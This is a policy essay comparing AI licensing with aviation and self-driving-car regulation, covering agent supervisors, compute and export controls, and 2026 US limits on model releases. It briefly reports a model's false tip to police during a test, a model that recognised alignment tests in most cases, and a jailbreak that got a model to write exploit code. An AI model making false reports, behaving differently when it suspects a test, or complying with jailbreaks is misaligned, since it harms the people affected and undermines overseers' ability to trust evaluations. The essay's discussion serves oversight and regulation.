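| Responsibility | Can lose certificate and income | Can lose job, and licence if there is one | Nothing to lose, so a person or company must answer for it |

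### A licence for users

A user has some claim to be the pilot because they choose the task and can stop it. The law usually makes the employer responsible for training staff, as the EU's AI Act does for people who oversee high-risk systems. A hospital, for example, can fit the training to the job and repeat it when the system changes, but no official checks the staff before they start. A licence would add an independent exam, and staff could take the result to another employer.

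For most professional uses, the exam would add little. A doctor who checks AI-written letters already has a medical licence, which requires being able to recognise a dangerous dose. The doctor may not know how the system behaves, for example that it tends to invent a plausible test result when the record has a gap, but the hospital can teach that in an afternoon. A national exam would have to cover hundreds of systems, and its questions would soon be out of date.

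People also propose restricting powerful models because someone might use them to build a weapon or attack a computer network. An exam is a poor defence against this because a skilled attacker would pass it. Aviation checks intentions separately from skill. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a proposed US rule for drones flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Key staff would need a security assessment, which may include a watchlist check, an immigration check and a fingerprint-based criminal records check. The AI equivalent is Microsoft's proposal to identify customers in sensitive uses. A security researcher who wanted a model with fewer safeguards against hacking could prove their identity, employer and purpose without taking a pilot's exam.

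### Supervisors of AI agents

Overseeing AI agents is more like an airline dispatcher's job than a pilot's. A dispatcher follows several flights at once and can delay or cancel one that looks unsafe. The FAA requires a written and a practical test for this work, but no medical certificate. However, each flight has a pilot on board to deal with an emergency, while an AI agent has nobody in that position, and its supervisor may be the only person who could notice a mistake.

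The remote pilot of a small drone has more direct control. Under current US rules (Part 107), the pilot must pass a written test, take refresher training every two years and normally keep the drone in sight. Flying more than one drone at a time requires special permission. If the same limit applied to AI supervisors, each agent would need its own supervisor, and companies would lose much of the benefit of using agents.

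The right number of agents depends on how often they need attention. Suppose each agent asks for approval 12 times an hour, and a careful check takes half a minute. Ten agents would then take up all of the supervisor's time:

10 agents × 12 requests × 0.5 minutes = 60 minutes

With 20 agents, the supervisor would have 15 seconds for each request. Requiring a licence would not solve this, because even an expert can't properly read a long document in 15 seconds. The company's operating certificate should therefore limit the number of agents per supervisor. The FAA proposes to judge case by case any plans to fly several drones at once, which would allow it to set similar limits.

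Some systems leave a supervisor no chance to act. Lohn mentions cyber-defence systems that work too fast for a person to intervene, and a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. The car industry's safety standard accounts for this by rating each hazard from A to D according to its severity, its likelihood and how easily someone can control it. A common hazard that could kill gets level B if the driver can control it easily, but level D, the strictest, if control is difficult or impossible. Lohn roughly equates level B with one failure in 10 million hours and level D with one in 100 million.

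By that rough measure, a machine with an effective human driver can be allowed to fail ten times as often as one without. A company could misuse this allowance by appointing a supervisor who has no real chance of stopping an error. The regulator should therefore test whether supervisors can intervene, and give credit only for the errors they stop.

Airlines use simulators to test how pilots respond to an engine failure. An employer could similarly plant errors in the work that agents send for approval. If a supervisor caught 12 of 20, the employer would know a second check was necessary. It could repeat the exercise during ordinary shifts, when people are tired or bored. The results would be better evidence of how well the supervisor catches errors than a written exam taken years earlier.

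The exercise would have to use the system that the supervisor oversees. A pilot needs a type rating for a particular airliner, and the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* stresses that pilots must understand how their automation works and how it goes wrong. But an airliner type stays in service for decades, while a company may replace its AI model several times a year. If the government issued a rating for each model, the model would often be replaced before examiners had finished writing the test. Approving the employer's method of testing its supervisors would be more practical for the regulator.

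### How drone and road regulators chose

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly out of their operators' sight. The law gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to finish it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was still unpublished on 3 December, so its details could change.

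Part 108 would move responsibility from the pilot to the company. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, while those with larger fleets or with heavier or faster drones would need an operating certificate, a training programme and a safety management system. A company with a certificate would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee safety and staff training, and flight coordinators to watch the flights and intervene if necessary. The FAA would not require either to hold an airman certificate. The law firm Pillsbury calls this a key difference from Part 107, under which the individual operator is responsible. The company would still have to record who was assigned to each flight, so investigators could find the people involved.

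The proposal drew more than 3,000 public comments. Many operators objected that flight coordinators would give the drone only high-level commands and could not fly it by hand (DLA Piper, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule*, 2025). They said this removed human intervention as a safety backstop. Smaller operators and public safety agencies also feared the cost of running a full safety management system.

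The objection about manual control applies to AI agents too. If a supervisor can stop an agent only by sending it a message, the stop depends on the same software that may have failed. The supervisor needs a separate way to cut the agent's access to email, payments or files. Part 108 also deals with a more limited danger than many AI systems would pose. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the proposed rule would bar drones from carrying people, keep them at or below 400 feet and require an operator to get approval for each area where it flew.

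British law on self-driving cars sets out in more detail when a human stops being the driver. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers may authorise a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The authorisation specifies on which roads and in what conditions it may do so. A company must act as the "authorised self-driving entity", generally responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound.

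The law then distinguishes between vehicles with a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control, and those without one. The last column of the table applies the same distinction to a hospital's letter-writing system.

| Who is driving | Who has the main duties | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The driver | A doctor writes the letter and uses AI for suggestions |
| The vehicle, with a user-in-charge | The self-driving entity; the user must take over when asked | The system sends letters, and a doctor handles the cases it refers |
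| The vehicle, with no user-in-charge | The self-driving entity, and a licensed operator that detects and deals with problems | The system sends letters with no doctor on call |

A user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the vehicle drives itself. This protection normally ends if the vehicle signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. That time must be long enough for the user to prepare, and the vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also handle the situation safely if the user never responds. The user remains responsible for some other matters, such as unpaid tolls. A user who tampers with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to loses the protection.

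The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road when no one is in a position to control it and no licensed operator is overseeing it, unless the accused could not reasonably have known this. If someone dies as a result, the maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK, a transport industry association, supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. Writing on the website Net Zero Compare that month, Carrilho gave the government's target for implementation as 2027. The Act shows how lawmakers divided the duties, but there is no record yet of how well the division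 works.

The rule about handing over control would be useful for AI agents. A supervisor should not take the blame for an error that happened before they had time to understand the problem. Many agents also have an advantage over cars because they can wait for the supervisor to respond. An agent that gets no answer can leave a letter unsent, whereas a car on a motorway must keep moving until it finds somewhere safe to stop.

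Moving every duty to the company has a drawback, however. A pilot in command can refuse to fly, and the employer can dismiss the pilot but cannot take away the certificate. A pilot who agrees to an unsafe flight also risks losing the certificate. A flight coordinator without one has less protection and less to lose. The company's duties would be enough for most AI supervisors. But a personal licence could help in a few posts, such as that of a manager who can switch off a system that sorts emergency patients, if the licence gave its holder a legal right to stop the system.

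A personal licence would not have prevented Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test, because nobody was checking each action as the model took it. In the terms of Britain's self-driving vehicle law, the test had no user-in-charge. The relevant safeguard was an operator with a duty to detect problems.

### Is the model software or an operator?

A regulator could also treat the model as the pilot and make it pass the exam. Lohn considered this in 2020, under the heading "Is AI Software or an Operator". He accepted that AI is software, but noted that it can do tasks people associate with operators, such as driving. Examiners study a software product in great depth, but give each human operator a fairly short test and rely on experience and supervision for the rest.

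The difference partly reflects what examiners can afford. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for a series of tests without a single failure. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about:

3 ÷ number of tests

A perfect score on 300 tasks therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. An examiner would need 3 million tasks without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. At one task a minute, a human candidate would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A thousand copies of a model could finish in 50 hours, and the result would apply to every other copy running in the same way.

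Human operators vary, so they are less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake. Suppose each pilot has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a particular warning. Among 10,000 pilots who learned independently, about 100 would misunderstand it, and the others could point out the mistake. If one model flew all 10,000 aircraft, there would be a 1 percent chance that every copy would misunderstand the warning and a 99 percent chance that none would. The expected number of mistakes is 100 in both cases, but with one model there is a far greater chance of all 10,000 aircraft being affected. Real pilots are not fully independent, because they share textbooks and instructors, but they vary much more than copies of one model do.

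Lohn concluded that this shared risk and the opportunity for deeper testing made software standards more suitable for AI. He called operator-style licensing a promising subject for research but not a near-term solution. General-purpose agents, which came into wide use after he wrote, make the operator comparison more attractive, because software standards work best when a program has a defined task. But copying still creates the same shared risk and opportunity for testing.

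The FAA rejects the idea of AI as a crew member. Under the "Avoid Personification" principle in its roadmap, AI can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot. The agency's main concern is responsibility, which moves to the system's designer when automation takes over a task from a person. Describing the AI as a colleague could hide this and lead people to assume that the machine was answerable for its own mistakes. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable unless the law gives that responsibility to someone else.

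The FAA also has a practical reason. A pilot who thinks of the system as human may expect it to fail as a human would, by getting tired or hesitating, but automation can fail suddenly or continue without hesitation after its information has become wrong. The roadmap warns pilots that a system containing AI is not a person with whom they can "reason or negotiate". That description fits a language model less well than a landing aid, because a language model will discuss its answers at length. But the warning is more important for a language model, because a fluent explanation can persuade a supervisor that a wrong answer is right.

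Licensing a model would also leave it unclear what exactly held the licence, because the same weights could draft hospital letters under one set of instructions and trade shares under another. If the regulator suspended the licence over a bad trade, it might have to stop every copy, including the one at the hospital, whereas suspending a human pilot grounds one person. A model also has no income or career to protect, so the threat of suspension would influence only the company that earns money from it.

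Recurrent checks would also work differently, because people forget what they have learned while fixed weights stay the same. The FAA's roadmap would require a safety assessment of each new version of a system with fixed weights. It suggests that systems that keep learning in use may need continuous monitoring or repeated certification. An AI agent with a long-term memory may need similar treatment even if its weights are fixed.

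A regulator that gave a model a pilot's licence would be approving a particular version of a system for a particular job, with a company responsible for it. The design approval and the operating limits would already do that.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

The idea of licensing AI as a professional has gone furthest in medicine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues ask whether it is time to license clinical AI much as doctors and nurses are licensed. Licensing is attractive because regulators normally approve a medical device for a stated use, while a clinical assistant based on a language model might answer questions on almost any illness. A medical licence covers a similarly wide range of work, and new doctors become more independent as they gain supervised experience.

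The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorised this and the Food and Drug Administration approved or cleared the system. The bill therefore keeps a check on the product and adds permission to do a professional's job.

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial that allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could work alone in that class.

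This resembles a junior doctor's supervised practice, but 250 cases provide less assurance about a machine. Even if the doctors found no errors, by the rule of thumb the error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. A junior doctor's supervisors see a similarly small sample, but they can also rely on the doctor's years of medical school and on long experience of how human doctors develop. Nobody has comparable experience with AI prescribers, so the doctors would need to keep checking a sample of renewals after the system began to work alone.

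Utah gave Doctronic permission through a state programme that temporarily relaxes rules for companies testing AI. The system does part of a doctor's job, but the company holds the permission and would lose it if the trial went wrong. The permission therefore resembles an operating certificate with a narrow list of permitted uses. The medical comparison can still help regulators decide how to expand that list, for example by requiring a period of supervised work before adding each new class of drug.

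Corrigan and colleagues argue that existing agencies should oversee AI in their own industries, at least in the near term, because teaching industry experts about AI is easier than teaching AI experts about every industry. This supports letting medical regulators make the decision about prescriptions. But they also warn that a shortage of staff who understand AI and a lack of good tests could hold agencies back, and a medical board that has only examined people would face both problems.

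### Why an exam may mislead

A professional exam tests a small sample of a job, and examiners assume that the candidate will do the rest about as well. This is often reasonable for people, because someone who can land safely on several runways can probably land on another. The assumption is less reliable for AI. Lohn cites tests of Deep Speech 2, an older speech recognition system, against human listeners. On one set of clear recordings of people reading news text aloud, the system got 4.4 percent of words wrong and the humans 8.1 percent. On real recordings with background noise, the system got 21.6 percent wrong and the humans 11.8 percent. An exam that used only the clear recordings would have ranked the system above the humans and missed that it did worse than them with background noise.

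A wider exam can reduce that problem, but a model that recognises the exam is harder to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Such a test might give the model an opportunity to deceive its user.

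This figure weakens the evidence that a good test result provides, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model might have the same suspicion during ordinary work and behave the same way there. If a model passed 1,000 alignment tests without a failure, the rule of thumb would put its failure rate below 0.3 percent. If the regulator trusted only the 4 percent of tests in which the model did not consider that it might be being tested, 40 tests would remain and the upper limit would rise to 7.5 percent. Even those 40 might be unreliable, since a model can recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

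Human pilots also know when an examiner is sitting beside them. This matters little for a test of skill, because a pilot cannot land in a strong crosswind just by wanting to impress the examiner. It matters more for a test of conduct, because a pilot who normally skips the checklist can follow it on the day of the test. Airlines therefore also use flight recorders and reports from other crew members to see how pilots behave when no examiner is present.

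The same distinction applies to models. A model that solves a difficult diagnostic problem in an exam has shown that it can, provided it had not seen the answer before. But if it refuses to help with a cyberattack or fails at a dangerous task in an exam, a regulator cannot be sure it would do the same elsewhere. Exams are weakest at testing the qualities that would matter most in an unsupervised agent, such as honesty and respect for limits.

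Examiners can make tests more realistic by copying real tasks and mixing the copies with ordinary work. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its behaviour in service, and investigate any differences. This comparison requires the deployer's records and continues for as long as the model is in use, so giving examiners access to those records should be a condition of the deployer's operating certificate.

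## What would a data centre licence correspond to?

A data centre licence would correspond most closely to an airport certificate, but governments mainly want to license compute to control who uses it, and airport certificates do not serve that purpose. Aviation's four main approvals, for the design, the production system, the airline and the pilot, do not cover a data centre, whose operator may not have built any model and may not know which ones its customers use.

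### Four candidates from aviation

Consider a company that owns a data centre and rents its chips to AI developers and hosts.

The holder of an airport operating certificate maintains the runways, lights and signs, provides a fire and rescue service, controls vehicles on the airfield and inspects its own site. It serves many airlines without deciding whether their aircraft are airworthy. A data centre company has a similar role, providing power, cooling, networks and guards for customers whose models it did not build. However, a model needs a data centre the whole time it runs, while an aircraft needs an airport only to take off and land. Cutting the power to a data centre therefore stops its models immediately, unless the customer has copies elsewhere, whereas flights can be diverted from a closed airport. Microsoft's 2023 plan relied on this ability to stop models when it proposed using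 licensed data centres as a second set of brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

An air navigation facility, such as a radio beacon, gives pilots information, and its operator is responsible for keeping the signal accurate and available. A data centre runs the model rather than guiding it. The two are somewhat alike, because a faulty chip can corrupt the work of every customer who uses it, much as a faulty beacon can mislead every aircraft that follows it. But a shared service that other systems consult, such as a register of approved models, would be closer to a navigation facility.

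In training, a data centre company is more like a factory's landlord than a manufacturer. A production certificate holder controls the materials, the assembly and the final inspection. In AI, the developer does the comparable work of choosing the data, writing the training code and testing the result, while the data centre company supplies the building and machines. The same chips can also train a model one week and run many others the next.

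A repair station, one of the air agencies listed in the U.S. Code, works on the customer's aircraft and must certify that the work is sound. A data centre's technicians replace chips and cables but don't change the model. A company that fine-tunes models for others would be a better match for a repair station.

| Aviation approval | What its holder controls | Does a data centre operator control the same? |
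|---|---|---|
| Airport operating certificate | A shared site, its upkeep and its emergency services | Mostly, and it can also stop a model in use |
| Air navigation facility certificate | The accuracy and availability of a signal | Only in part, through reliable hardware |
| Production certificate | The whole process of building to a design | No, unless the developer owns the data centre |
| Air agency certificate (repair station) | Work on the customer's aircraft | No, unless it also fine-tunes models |

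An airport-style licence would suit physical security, power failures and emergency shutdowns. It would not help a regulator find an unapproved training run, because the FAA's airport certification is not meant to limit who may build or own an aircraft. To find such runs, regulators have borrowed from banking and export control.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes, but making an advanced chip takes a factory and months of work. Chips can also be counted, and two customers can't use the same computing time. Nvidia is the largest designer of advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A government can therefore influence thousands of AI companies by regulating a handful of suppliers.

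The price also limits who can buy chips in large quantities. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million. The black-market sales are also evidence that some chips get past the controls.

A large training run is hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in 100 days. It uses Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice:

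- **Work per chip:** 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.
- **Chips needed:** 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) = about 29,000.
- **Power:** 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment = about 40 megawatts.

Newer chips would reduce these numbers, but the developer would still need a large building and electricity supply. Power grid regulators already look for such sites. The law firm Steptoe describes draft rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. The rules would require operators to register if they have at least one megawatt of computing equipment at a high-voltage connection serving at least 20 megawatts of computing load. The purpose is to keep the grid stable, but an AI regulator could use a similar register to find data centres.

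### Training and inference

Licences for training and for inference would serve different purposes. Only a few companies train frontier models, each run lasts for weeks, and the danger of an unapproved model begins with training. A regulator could forbid data centres to supply more than a set amount of compute for one run unless the developer showed the training authorisation that Salvador proposed. The data centre's operator would check the authorisation once, then report the run if it exceeded its declared size.

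Inference involves far more customers and much smaller jobs than training. Moonshot AI's tests for hosts of Kimi K2 needed only 16 chips. A licence that covered every installation of that size would apply to ordinary companies and universities as well as the large cloud providers. The regulator would also learn little from it about safety in use, which depends mostly on the deployer.

Security is the best reason to license inference sites. A thief can steal weights from a computer that runs a model, not only from one that trained it, so any site holding the weights of a closed frontier model needs strong protection. The regulator could base security requirements on which weights a site holds instead of how many chips it has.

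Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, which the developer scores and uses to adjust the weights. Much of the work in such a training run is therefore inference. A regulator that watched only training would miss the abilities that reasoning models gain from using extra compute when they answer a question.

### What an operator can see

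The aviation certificate that a data centre licence would correspond to depends on what the operator sells. If the operator hosts a model and charges for each answer, it handles every request and may be able to read it. If it rents out chips, customers install their own software and can encrypt their files. If it leases a whole building, it may see little more than electricity use and network traffic.

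| Question | What a company renting out chips can observe | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Identity papers, payments and ownership records | A shell company or a reseller |
| How much compute does it use? | The number of chips and hours | Further chips rented from other operators |
| Is it training or inference? | Patterns in power use and network traffic | Reinforcement learning, or dummy work added as a disguise |
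| Which model is it? | Usually only what the customer declares | A false declaration |
| What is the model for? | Usually only what the customer declares | A false declaration |

Training normally keeps many chips busy together for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. Inference activity tends to rise and fall with users' working day, and the answers go to users outside the data centre. An operator can often tell the two apart from these patterns, although a customer who expects checks can alter the patterns.

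The regulator could require operators to read their customers' files, but giving staff at every data centre access to those files would put more people in a position to steal them. The hospital's letters contain medical records, and a developer's weights are what thieves most want.

A know-your-customer rule avoids much of this problem because it relies on customers' identity and unusual behaviour. Banks follow such rules even though they often don't see what their customers' money buys. Similarly, a data centre operator could report the total compute it supplied to a developer without seeing the model, and the developer could separately declare what it had trained. If the developer declared 10²⁶ operations but had rented enough chips for three times as many, the regulator would know to ask about the rest.

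### Controls on chips and remote access

The United States already controls some foreign data centres through the chips they buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues the export licences. Exporters don't need a licence for each shipment of approved goods to "validated end users", foreign buyers that the government has vetted in advance. In 2024 BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a version for data centres, which is the closest existing American model for a data centre certificate. It works a little like a production certificate, since the government examines the organisation first and then needs to check fewer individual deliveries.

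The Biden administration expanded the idea in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to allocate computing power to countries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule also revised the data centre authorisations, with baseline security duties that would start in January 2026. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so those duties were never tested in practice.

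Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, because BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Some may also have bought chips through subsidiaries. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters needed a licence to supply companies with a Chinese parent, a requirement that predated the Diffusion Rule.

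The government closed much of the rental route on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

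Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes:

- **One H100:** 989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP.
- **The threshold:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s.

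At the same 40 percent efficiency, 760 of these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could run about 47 copies of the 16-chip installation that Moonshot used for its tests. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training while still allowing a good deal of inference.

| Part of the rule | What it means |
|---|---|
| Linked data centres | Sites that share resources and work as a unit count together |
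| Change of use | An operator needs a licence if it begins serving such customers above the threshold after it has received the chips |
| Existing services | Operators already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Recommender systems | No licence for commercial systems that, for example, suggest products or social media posts |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence for advanced chips whoever the customer is, because of the risk of diversion |
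| US companies in those five countries | Exempt from that country-based licence if the supplier files the required reports |

BIS decides applications for the remote-access licence case by case. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A supplier needs the licence if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so ignoring obvious warning signs is not a defence.

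The rule is narrower than the data centre licence Microsoft proposed. It controls the supply and use of chips, so a data centre with no Chinese customers can avoid the remote-access licence whatever its other customers are training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on shipping chips, which is different from making models safe for the public.

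The exemption for recommender systems also shows how much the rule depends on knowing a customer's purpose. A social media company could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator would have to rely on the customer's word, a contract, or the patterns of use it can observe.

An earlier rule came closer to examining the data centre itself. In January 2026 the government agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register, exporters must certify that the recipient has adequate security procedures and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips' performance. According to Pillsbury, the laboratory may test a sample from each batch. The recipient must also have know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access, and total shipments of a product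 to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers. These conditions combine a check on the goods with a check on the site, as aviation does, although the chip test measures speed rather than the safety of a model.

Suppliers have added restrictions of their own. Ten days before the November rule took effect, Downing reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. A chip company can act quickly because its partners need its products, but it doesn't have to give them the hearing or appeal that the FAA owes a certificate holder.

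### Ways round a compute licence

Falling compute needs are the most serious limit. At the rate Salvador cites, the compute required for a given level of performance would halve six times in four years, and the 29,000-chip training run would need only about 450 chips:

29,000 ÷ 2⁶ = about 450

A developer could then repeat the run below the November rule's threshold without better chips. The regulator could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more harmless users. Supporters of compute controls can reply that the newest abilities will usually appear first in the largest projects, so a licence gives governments and companies time to prepare before those abilities become cheap. This is a good argument for a temporary control, but it does not show that a model will be safe by the time a small company can train it.

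A developer could also spread training over several sites. If ten operators each rented it 500 chips, each might see a customer below the threshold. Banks face a similar problem when criminals split one large deposit into many small ones. The rule on linked data centres helps, because sites have to exchange information to train one model together. But the sites may belong to different companies, none of which can see the whole run. Operators would need to report large customers to a regulator that could add up the totals. Inference is easier to divide, since separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

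An ordinary domestic licence does not cover foreign facilities. The United States reaches them by attaching conditions to chips made with its technology, wherever the chips are. The November rule still applies when a foreign company has built a controlled US chip into its own product, however small the chip's share of the product's value. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. This gives the United States much more influence than it would have over a foreign airport. But that influence depends on foreign companies wanting American technology, and the conditions give them a reason to develop alternatives. An agreement between the main chip-producing and chip-using countries would last longer, though it would be harder to negotiate.

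A developer that owns its data centre has no outside operator to check its identity or report an unusual training run. Under a know-your-customer rule, the company would have to investigate itself. So the licence would have to apply to the facility, whether or not its owner rents out chips, and inspectors would need access to the facility's records. Chip makers could report large sales to help the regulator find these data centres.

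This would work for a site with tens of thousands of chips, but not for every small server. The 760-chip threshold corresponds to only about one megawatt, so a register of 20-megawatt sites could miss a cluster that needs a licence under the November rule. Computers that run downloaded models in homes and offices are smaller still.

### Would licensing favour large cloud companies?

A licence has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more chips. Suppose guards, security engineers and customer checks cost $5 million a year. That is $50 per chip for an operator with 100,000 chips and $5,000 per chip for one with 1,000. If each chip earns $2 an hour and is never idle, it brings in about $17,500 a year, so the small operator would spend more than a quarter of its revenue on compliance, compared with about 0.3 percent for the large one.

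Microsoft's plan addressed this objection by letting any operator qualify. That is better than a list of favoured companies, but it doesn't help an operator that can't afford to meet the standard. The regulator could scale some duties to the size of the site and let small operators share inspectors and customer-checking services. But it should not relax the protection of frontier weights at small sites, because a thief would choose the least secure site.

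The data that operators collect could also harm competition. Several large cloud companies develop their own models and rent chips to rival developers. A duty to monitor training runs would give these companies a reason to gather information about a rival's plans, such as the size of its next model and when training will finish. The operator's compliance staff could send that information directly to the regulator and keep it from colleagues who develop and sell models. A licence should require this separation, and inspectors should check it.

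The November rule favours some companies because of their nationality as well as their size. A US company can receive advanced chips in Malaysia without the country-based licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS justifies the difference by the risk of diversion, and American officials can more easily investigate a company headquartered in the United States. But a Malaysian operator with excellent security still has to apply, even though a careless American one does not. A licence based on inspecting each site would judge both by the same standard.

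## What did US control of model releases in 2026 approve?

In June 2026, the US government limited who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no law required either company to hold a licence. Officials approved particular customers and, in Anthropic's case, accepted particular safeguards. They published no standard that the models had to meet.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence,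 consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the order sets no waiting period before release to the public.

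The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. Amodei's plan would test for that ability too.

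### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

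Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

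Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same exploit code. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

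On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

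Officials let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. They based the decision on who would use the model rather than on safeguards alone.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before any wider release, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

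The next day, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI agreed to it because it considered this the quickest way to a broad release.

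CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

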